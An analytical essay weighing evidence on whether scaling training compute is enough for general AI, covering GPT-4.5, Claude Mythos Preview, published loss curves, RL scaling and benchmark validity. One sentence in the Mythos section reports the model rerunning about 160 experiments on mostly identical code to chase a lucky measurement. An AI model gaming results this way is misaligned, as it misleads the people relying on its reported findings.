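Assessments of GPT-4.5 were mixed. Interconnects reports very large gains on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and strong results on questions about individual people, but only middling scores in coding and technical work. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o 60% of the time for everyday use and nearly 70% for professional work. In informal polls by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, however, most people preferred the writing of GPT-4o, the smaller model. OpenAI seemed unsure how to present GPT-4.5. It wrote in the first system card,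 the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", then removed the line from a later version.

### The missing comparison

Much of the disappointment came from comparing GPT-4.5 with models that had gone through a different kind of training. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, some months earlier, and reinforcement learning had made it much better at mathematics and code. GPT-4.5 had no such training. A proper experiment would have varied the size of the pretrained model and the reasoning training separately:

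| | Smaller pretrained model | Larger pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
| With reasoning training | o1 and o3 | None available at the time |

GPT-4.5 and o1 differ in both size and reasoning training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Comparing GPT-4.5 with a smaller model that also lacks reasoning training isolates size better, and the larger model does better on most measures. The most important missing case is a large model with reasoning training, because scale and reasoning training may reinforce each other. Chen argued that a model needs knowledge before it can learn to reason, and Interconnects points to findings that reinforcement learning works better on larger models. If so, testing a large model without reasoning training shows only part of the benefit of its size.

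Even the top row is not a clean comparison. Interconnects suspects that OpenAI used GPT-4.5 internally to train the later versions of GPT-4o through distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. If so, the large run also improved the model it was being compared with, and the measured gap between them understates what the extra compute achieved. But this would also help the sceptics, because if a much smaller model can absorb most of the benefit, a large model may be needed only to develop an ability the first time.

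GPT-4.5's training recipe was also old by the time the model was released. Its training data ended in October 2023, and The Decoder suggests that later progress with synthetic data helps explain why Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it in many areas. Anthropic told Interconnects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Chen also said that OpenAI had stopped the GPT-4.5 run at certain points, studied what was happening and restarted it, but described this as normal for all its large models.

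The result therefore counts more against the strategy of relying on raw pretraining compute than against the claims about loss or tasks. Ten times the compute did lower loss and improve most scores, but it was not the cheapest way to a better product in 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an even earlier Claude model and regarded this as a disaster. GPT-4.5 also cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices at the time.

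### The run that nobody carried out

After GPT-4.5, many people expected the next model to show whether scaling had stopped working. GPT-5 came out in the summer of 2025, but Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less pretraining compute on it than on GPT-4.5. Choosing not to do a larger run does not show that it would fail, but headlines presented this as confirmation that scaling was dead.

Transformer gives two reasons why OpenAI might have held back even if scaling still worked. One was a shortage of chips. According to You's estimates, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a 10²⁷ FLOP run would have occupied roughly half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and test new training methods. The other reason was that, for a while, reasoning training gave comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. You did not expect a 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining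 run until 2027.

If either reason is right, pretraining should grow again once chips are plentiful and the easy gains from reasoning have run out. If scaling has hit a real wall, more pretraining should not help. Later evidence favours the supporters of scaling, because pretraining loss at OpenAI began to fall quickly in 2026, though better algorithms and data may explain much of the fall. Interconnects had called GPT-4.5 "ahead of its time" and predicted that models of its scale would be common and fast within about a year. In 2026 Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4.5 and the much later GPT-5.5 had similar losses, which is consistent with calling GPT-4.5 ahead of its time, although models with the same loss can differ in size.

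### Meta and xAI

In March 2026, Marcus named two more failures in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*. Meta's latest model was good but not great, and fell short of what its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had hoped for. At xAI, most of the founders had left, and Elon Musk had said the company was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Marcus called the two efforts among the most expensive scientific experiments in history, and counted both as evidence against the idea that spending more on compute and data leads to general capability.

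xAI had certainly tried scale. Its Colossus data centre in Memphis was thought to be the only single site large enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 2025, and some people suggested that xAI had completed one. Other estimates put the run closer to 10²⁶. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had received, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought that xAI had tried to reach a result by brute force, because "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy."

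Musk's remark points to the same explanation. If xAI was badly built, the assumption of a sound recipe was false, and its models are weak evidence of what the same compute could do elsewhere. But the owner of a disappointing company has good reason to blame its organisation rather than the plan. If the explanation is right, a rebuilt xAI should do better with similar resources. The early signs were not encouraging. In November, after SpaceX had acquired xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that it should probably give up and supply its compute to others.

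Meta is a weaker example of failure. On 8 April 2026, a few weeks after Marcus's article, it released Muse Spark, the first frontier model from its reorganised AI laboratory. R&D World reported that the model came fourth on a composite index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, scoring 52 against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57 for the two leaders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If this was the model Marcus had in mind, "good but not great" is a fair description. But it scored only one point below Anthropic's best public model, so treating its score as evidence that scaling has failed would mean treating Opus 4.6's score the same way. Meta's result also cannot be placed on a scaling curve without a reliable figure for the model's training compute.

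A simple calculation shows how much one laboratory's failure should count. Let W be the claim that there is a wall, so that no team could get a large gain at a given scale, and suppose that someone gives it a 50% chance. If W is true, a team has a 95% chance of a disappointing result. If W is false, it still has a 40% chance, because many runs go wrong. After one disappointing run, belief in W rises to

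0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%.

Now suppose that a second team, working independently at the same scale, gets a large gain. This had a 5% chance under W and a 60% chance otherwise, so belief in W falls to

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.60) ≈ 17%.

The success is stronger evidence than the failure because a team can fail for many reasons but would rarely succeed if the goal were impossible. The calculation assumes that the two runs were at the same scale and that the gain was real.

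Differences of this kind between teams are common. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) studied thousands of publicly released models and found that teams with the same budget can produce models with very different capabilities, largely because of post-training. It therefore estimates, for each task, the best performance that developers can reliably reach with a given amount of compute. This boundary stayed stable over time for most tasks, though notably not for mathematical reasoning. When a model performs well below the boundary, the cause is mainly its developer's choices, so a disappointing run would be stronger evidence about scale if it came from a team whose earlier models had been on the boundary.

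The contrast between laboratories shows that buying enough chips does not guarantee a leading model. It barely weakens the sufficiency claim, which was always conditional on competent use of present methods. A sceptic can fairly reply that "competent use" should not be stretched to include whatever research the successful laboratories did.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's largest jump came a month after Marcus's article, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. A leak, reported in Mowshowitz's *AI #162*, had already revealed that the company was holding back the model, which was larger than Opus, until then its largest class. The *System Card* (2026) describes a striking leap over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, Anthropic gave it only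 to selected partners for defensive work.

These are some of the scores that R&D World compiled, in per cent. The last column gives the better result of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro where a score was available:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 53.4 | 77.8 | 57.7 |
| GraphWalks (searching very long inputs) | 38.7 | 80.0 | 21.4 |
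| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 40.0 | 56.8 | 44.4 |
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 42.3 | 97.6 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.3 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 91.1 | 92.7 | 92.6–93.6 |

The size of the jump depends on which model Mythos Preview is compared with. On the mathematics olympiad, it scored 55 points more than Opus 4.6 but only about two more than GPT-5.4, so most of that gain brought Anthropic level with a rival. The gains in software repair and long inputs are large compared with every competitor. On the last two tests, all the models scored so close to the maximum that a better model could not have scored much higher.

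Anthropic also asked whether its progress had sped up. It fitted one straight line to its earlier models' scores on its capabilities index and another to the later models' scores, then compared the slopes. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the first line ended. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Some of the older tests might also have leaked into the model's training data. Anthropic checked for memorised answers and left out one image benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not rule out memorisation.

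Anthropic's new model is larger and much better than Opus 4.6, but its methods and substantial post-training also differ, so one comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by its human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, mainly to find out whether AI had done the work, and concluded that it had not. The company keeps the details secret and concedes that this is the part of its case it is least able to support publicly, although outside reviewers saw more.

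Mowshowitz gives size a larger role in *Claude Mythos #3*, arguing that the model is roughly where one would expect given its size and the time that had passed, and that the real break in the trend was Anthropic working out how to train a model of that size usefully. If so, size and method cannot be treated as rival causes, because the new method may have made the larger size useful. Training a small model with the new method and a large one with the old could separate their effects. Anthropic may have done this privately, since it regularly tests ideas on small models before a large run, but it has published no such comparison.

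On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his statement that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP includes models that advanced the frontier. If Mythos Preview was one of them, it used no more training compute than GPT-4.5 probably did fourteen months earlier, with far better results. Those results would then be an example of gains from a larger model and a better training recipe rather than from record compute.

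Mythos Preview was another test of the sufficiency claim in which the run produced a better model but not a general one. Marcus objected that it was not even better at biology than its predecessor, and Mowshowitz agreed that it was not better than most people at all cognitive tasks. Anthropic judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. In one case, after some optimisation work, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Still, the April scores should have surprised anyone who took GPT-4.5 as proof that larger models no longer brought worthwhile gains, and made them less confident in that view.

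### Runs that stay out of sight

These cases are all public because a company released a model or somebody leaked news of one. A model that is never released, such as Claude 3.5 Opus, is hard to interpret. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic released the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and promised the larger Opus later in the year. It never released Opus, and it removed the promise from its website.

Understanding AI gives two explanations for why Anthropic had not released its new Opus model. Bloomberg reported that the schedule had slipped and that the leading laboratories were disappointed with their recent large runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished training Opus, and that the model performed well and scaled as expected. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic kept it in-house to write training data for Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers during training.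 Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep it in-house, because large models cost more to run. It charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Understanding AI says both explanations may be right. If Opus had been dramatically better, Anthropic could have charged a high price for it, as OpenAI did when it began charging $200 a month for access to its best version of o1. This argument was reasonable in 2024, and it suggests that Opus was only modestly better than Sonnet. It is weaker evidence about the gain from scale, because a Sonnet trained with Opus's help would not be an independent comparison.

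Mythos Preview was then a clear exception to the rule that companies release their best models. Anthropic restricted access to it for months, for reasons unrelated to poor performance. The company cited security, and R&D World argued that a shortage of computing capacity probably also shaped the decision. Claude's website had been available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, and Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token to run as Opus. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says it added safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and offered the same model without them to a few trusted partners as Mythos 5.

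A hypothetical example shows how such decisions distort the record. Suppose that half of all very large runs succeed, and that developers release 90% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. Then 75% of the released models are successes, and anyone who studies only those will think scaling works far more reliably than it does. An unreleased model has an 88% chance of being a failure. If cost and safety instead lead developers to keep half of their successes in-house, that chance falls to 58%. It was sensible to regard a missing model as a bad sign in 2024, but by 2026 it was much weaker evidence of failure.

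Selection can therefore bias the record in either direction. Companies have little reason to describe runs that went wrong, which makes scaling look better than it is, but they may also hold back their strongest systems, which makes it look worse. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed three unreleased internal models, the newest of which scored well above its best public model. Kaplan acknowledged in the same article that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. Even these disclosures covered only models the companies chose to chart, and a full record would also include the runs they abandoned.

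## Records across many models: separating compute from other causes

One lucky or badly managed training run distorts a comparison of two models more than it distorts a record of all a developer's models. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published such a record, giving the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Jared Kaplan responded with the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models since Claude 1. Both were writing about how to slow AI development. Pachocki proposed common limits, based partly on loss, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan replied that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The figures they released also help to show what has made models better.

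### The two loss curves

OpenAI tested 13 models on the same held-out sample of its own code. Their loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. Apart from GPT-4.5, the loss then changed little for almost three years, before dropping to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. An unreleased model had already reached 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. The lines fall by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other fits give a speed-up of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

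Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. If the 2026 rate continued, released models would reach that range about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the forecast doesn't specify a task, almost any impressive new ability would appear to confirm it.

The forecast extrapolates from OpenAI's experience in mathematics, where groundbreaking results began once the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but not the inference that lower loss caused the results. Nearly everything about these models improves over time, so any two measures of them will be correlated.

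Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 with Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, stayed there for the next two Sonnets, and reached 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The average fall over the whole period was about 0.020 a year. Whether the curve turns sharply downwards in 2026, as 机器之心 describes it, depends on which models one counts. Among Anthropic's announced models, the lowest loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 between April and November 2026, a rate of 0.022 a year, which is hardly faster. The rate doubles to 0.043 only if the end point is the company's best unreleased model, at 0.225, but the earlier part of the curve includes no unreleased models. METR also thinks that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

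Each company tests its models on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 and GPT-3.5's 0.99 therefore don't show that Claude 1 predicted text three times as well. The test data affects the loss because some text is easier to predict. Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a model's errors on a passage add up to 600 bits, its loss is 3 bits per token when the passage is split into 200 tokens and 2.4 when it is split into 250, even though the predictions are equally good.

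Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes this difference, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies may need to do so. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also made one direct comparison by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample with the same tokenizer. It reported a loss of 0.819, close to the figure for the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

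### Doubts about the measurements

OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that its chart may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens that are harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse relative to GPT-4 than it was. This could explain part of the flat stretch that began with GPT-4o, but not the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again.

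The held-out sample is also small, as OpenAI admits, though comparing models on the same text cancels out some of the chance error. The sample's narrowness is a bigger problem. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they had trained on. If OpenAI put more code, or code more like its own, into its 2026 training data, loss on this sample would also fall faster than loss on text in general. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible. OpenAI could test this by publishing the same models' losses on a large and varied body of text.

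Training choices can also change the loss without changing how good the finished model is. Kaplan lists several, including how the developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining and whether it adds other objectives to next-token prediction. Kaplan worries that companies facing a limit on loss could use such choices to make a model look weaker, at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. The same choices could also distort a loss curve unintentionally. For example, a learning-rate schedule distorted the 2020 scaling study that Kaplan led.

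### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan presented each model's loss alongside its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 reports these figures, and IT之家 reports the same figures for the older models, apart from rounding. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
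| OpenAI | o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
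| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnets have the same pretraining loss, so the ten-point gain from the first to the third almost certainly came from post-training. Kaplan attributes the gain to large-scale RL. The comparison isn't perfect, because two pretrained models can have the same average loss but be good at different things. The gains of o1 and o3 combine the effects of RL and of compute used when answering.

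GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. A similar pattern appears on a smaller scale at Anthropic, where the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. A developer who pretrains a good model can count on a certain level of ability, and post-training may add a great deal more.

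The rise in index score that accompanies a given fall in loss also varies. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell five times as far but the score rose by only 27 points, even though OpenAI had another year and a half to improve post-training. Pachocki, by contrast, expects each small reduction to bring a larger leap in intelligence as loss approaches its floor.

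It would be a mistake to rely heavily on these ratios, because of how the index works. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation, explains that the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, the theory gives every model an ability θ and every test a difficulty d:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

The parameter *a* sets how sharply the score rises as ability passes the difficulty of the test. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. But the distances between abilities depend on the formula. A different formula could stretch the upper part of the scale and leave the models in much the same order. The ranking of o3 above GPT-4.5 is therefore more secure than any claim that one gain in points represents twice as much progress as another.

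Comparisons between the companies need particular care because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in the publicly available one. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are also its own, and few results link them to Epoch's, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public scores.

It is harder to explain why neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows an acceleration in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest a reason. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a longer answer, and progress in the latter can raise benchmark scores while loss stays almost flat. Both indices let models write as much as is useful, so they register both kinds of progress.

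On this account, OpenAI's models improved mainly at using long answers in 2024 and 2025 and mainly at prediction in 2026, while the total rose steadily. That would require the first kind of progress to have slowed at about the time the second sped up. This could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and computers back to pretraining, but a faulty loss measurement would produce the same mismatch. METR calls the explanation a hypothesis. Testing it would require scoring old and new models under the same token limit.

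### How reinforcement learning scales

Since RL can raise scores so much without lowering loss, how well scaling in the broad sense will work depends on how much each further increase in RL compute improves ability. Developers have published far less about this than about pretraining. Amodei's remark that scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time doesn't specify how steeply they rise.

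Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimated how steeply scores rise with compute, using charts OpenAI released with o1. In them, a hundredfold increase in answer-time compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to about 80%. The line for RL compute was about half as steep, so the same improvement would take a ten-thousandfold increase in RL compute.

Ord argued that RL had nevertheless brought large gains for little extra compute, because developers started from almost none of it. Suppose pretraining uses one unit of compute and RL uses a ten-thousandth of a unit. Increasing RL ten-thousandfold only doubles the total, to two units. A second ten-thousandfold increase, which brings the same gain in ability, raises the total to 10,001 units. RL therefore stops bringing gains for little extra compute at about the point where it uses as much compute as pretraining. According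 to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training had started to reach that point by mid-2026.

Critics of Ord's estimates replied that comparisons between public models mix changes in the pretrained model, the post-training and the test settings, so a single generation of models can't establish a general law. They also argued that answer-time compute, besides being a running cost, can help train later models. A developer can let a model reason at length, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model on them. The next model may then reach the same answers with less reasoning, so training would account for some of the gain that seemed to come from longer answers.

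Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They described each training run with an S-shaped curve:

score = S + (A − S) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

S is the score before RL, C is the RL compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the score has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how quickly the score rises. Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, while others, such as how the team normalised the training signal, mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. With the best recipe, a curve fitted to the earlier part of a 100,000-hour run predicted the rest well. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, which supports the view that pretraining and RL reinforce each other.

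The middle of an S-curve looks almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. The straight lines that Amodei and Ord describe could therefore still reach a ceiling further up, and a developer who has seen only the middle of the curve can't be sure where that ceiling is. A run that levels off may show only that one recipe has reached its limit on one pretrained model and one set of problems. The experiments were also much smaller than a frontier training run.

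Records of the whole field roughly support the idea that RL sped up progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that these dates roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models. The match is loose, since April 2024 was five months before OpenAI released even a preview of o1. Either the estimated date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

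### What training compute explains at Anthropic

Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is the most direct evidence about compute from a leading developer. The figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish also said many recent gains came from better algorithms and not only from more compute.

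The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos's jump in capability, reports that before the disclosure, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had guessed from Anthropic's total supply of compute that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's long-term trend in training compute gives roughly the same figure. A large increase in compute accompanied Anthropic's largest jump in capability if Greenblatt was right, but not if Mythos stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP.

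An older comparison avoids this uncertainty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but scored slightly higher on Anthropic's index. Even allowing for its more favourable test conditions, its performance was at least close to GPT-4.5's.

Kaplan writes that algorithms have improved so quickly that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of capability than loss. A developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any single run. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. The final run's FLOP count leaves out most of the experiments from which researchers learned how to do that run.

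METR has studied the causes of Anthropic's progress more closely than any other outside group. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining internal data on benchmark scores, algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and interviewing staff. Their main estimate, quoted by Mowshowitz, was that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

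METR ruled out compute as the reason that progress sped up, but did not show that progress would have continued without more of it. Suppose that growing compute adds 10 points to a developer's score every year, while everything else adds 5 points in the first year and 20 in the second. Progress doubles, from 15 points to 30. Compute explains none of the acceleration, because its contribution didn't change, but it still supplies a third of the second year's gain. Anthropic's training compute did grow, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an account of the METR report.

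METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. Even if METR is right, compute may have contributed indirectly, because AI assistants and the experiments they help design both run on it. Pachocki, by contrast, attributes OpenAI's steep fall in loss mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, but he does not separate research from compute.

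Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of a roughly 100-page report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks.

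The estimated size of the acceleration depends on the shape one expects the trend to take. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted well. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone are consistent with a jump and no later change in the growth rate, and that the case for continuing acceleration depends on the internal models. A one-off cause, such as a larger pretrained model, would explain a jump better than a steady increase in AI's help with research would. Both causes could also have acted together, with Mythos producing the jump and then speeding up later research.

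### Algorithms that work better at scale

Dividing progress between compute and algorithms assumes that each contributes independently. But many algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, helping little in small training runs and much more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only some parts of the network, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A researcher who tested the design only at the smaller scale might reasonably discard it.

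Scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss, the part above the floor, falls as C^(−a) with an old method and as C^(−b) with a new one, where b is larger than a. The saving is the compute that the old method would need to match the new one, divided by the compute that the new one used:

saving = k × C^(b/a − 1)

where k is a constant. If b is only 11% larger than a, the saving grows about 3.6-fold over five orders of magnitude, which is the increase in Davidson's example. A small difference in slope, hard to detect in cheap experiments, can therefore matter greatly in an expensive run.

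In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the gain from better algorithms depends strongly on the scale of training. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, taken from the literature, added less than another factor of ten. The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of scales and found that the Transformer's loss fell with a steeper exponent. Extrapolating this difference to the largest models accounted for a gain of 6,930 times, most of it from the move to Transformers. For small models, algorithmic progress had been much slower than the earlier estimate implied. The 6,930-fold figure relies on extrapolating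 small experiments over many orders of magnitude, so it is much less certain than the small-scale results.

Davidson uses a second invented example to show how a company might measure its own progress. In 2025 it trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. If the company had used the new algorithms at the old scale, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result. The table gives all four cases as the compute that the 2025 algorithms would need:

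| | Trained with 10²⁵ FLOP | Trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 algorithms | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 algorithms | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10 × 10²⁵ |

The total improvement is a factor of 10. If one adds the compute first, compute contributes a factor of 3 and algorithms a factor of 3.3. If one adds the algorithms first, they contribute a factor of 2.5 and compute a factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share is 48% in the first case and 60% in the second. Neither order is more correct, since part of the gain comes only from having both.

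The difference is modest here because the company's compute only tripled. Davidson argues that companies exaggerate the gain from algorithms only slightly, because they probably measure their progress every few months and scale changes little in that time. Over the decade that Gundlach's team studied, compute grew by many orders of magnitude, so the ambiguity is much larger. The extra compute would have achieved far less without the Transformer, which would itself have looked like a useful but minor improvement at the earlier scale.

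The simple claim that ever larger training runs drove recent progress therefore fits the evidence from 2026 poorly, at least at Anthropic. Compute was still plausibly necessary for much of that progress, both because some algorithms work well only at scale and because researchers find new algorithms by running experiments. If the new algorithms refine present methods, this evidence does little to weaken the sufficiency claim. If some of them are basic new ideas, the gains partly support the sceptics, who said such ideas would be needed. Anthropic and METR have kept secret the details that would show which is the case. Companies could help without disclosing that much, for example by publishing all four entries of a table like Davidson's for their own models.

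## Tests of generality

The sufficiency claim is about general capability, so testing it requires a way to recognise a general system. Definitions of such a system differ. Sarma and colleagues mainly mean one that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, means one that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it runs a series of reasoning tests based on this definition. A system that had practised every existing occupation for the equivalent of a thousand years might meet Sarma and colleagues' definition but not ARC Prize's.

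### What a score measures

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that tests designed for people have construct validity when given to models, meaning that they measure what their designers say they measure. Psychologists check whether young children understand other minds by telling a story in which someone doesn't know that an object has moved, then asking where that person will look for it. A four-year-old who answers correctly has probably worked out what the character believes, but a language model may have read hundreds of versions of the story. *What General Intelligence Requires* cites research in which GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most of a broad set of such tests, and work by another team in which models' scores dropped substantially when researchers reworded the questions. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Mancoridis and colleagues, in which models passed tests on the definitions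 of concepts they grasped only incoherently, so a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

Contamination is a more direct problem, because if the questions and answers were in the training data, a high score may show only that the model memorized them. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of contamination across widely used tests. They recommend questions that change every month, questions that a program generates during the test, and hidden questions under strict access controls.

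Keeping a test's questions secret doesn't stop developers from training towards it. A company that knows the format can write thousands of similar questions and use reinforcement learning to improve its model on them. The model genuinely gets better at questions of that kind, but the improvement may not extend to anything else.

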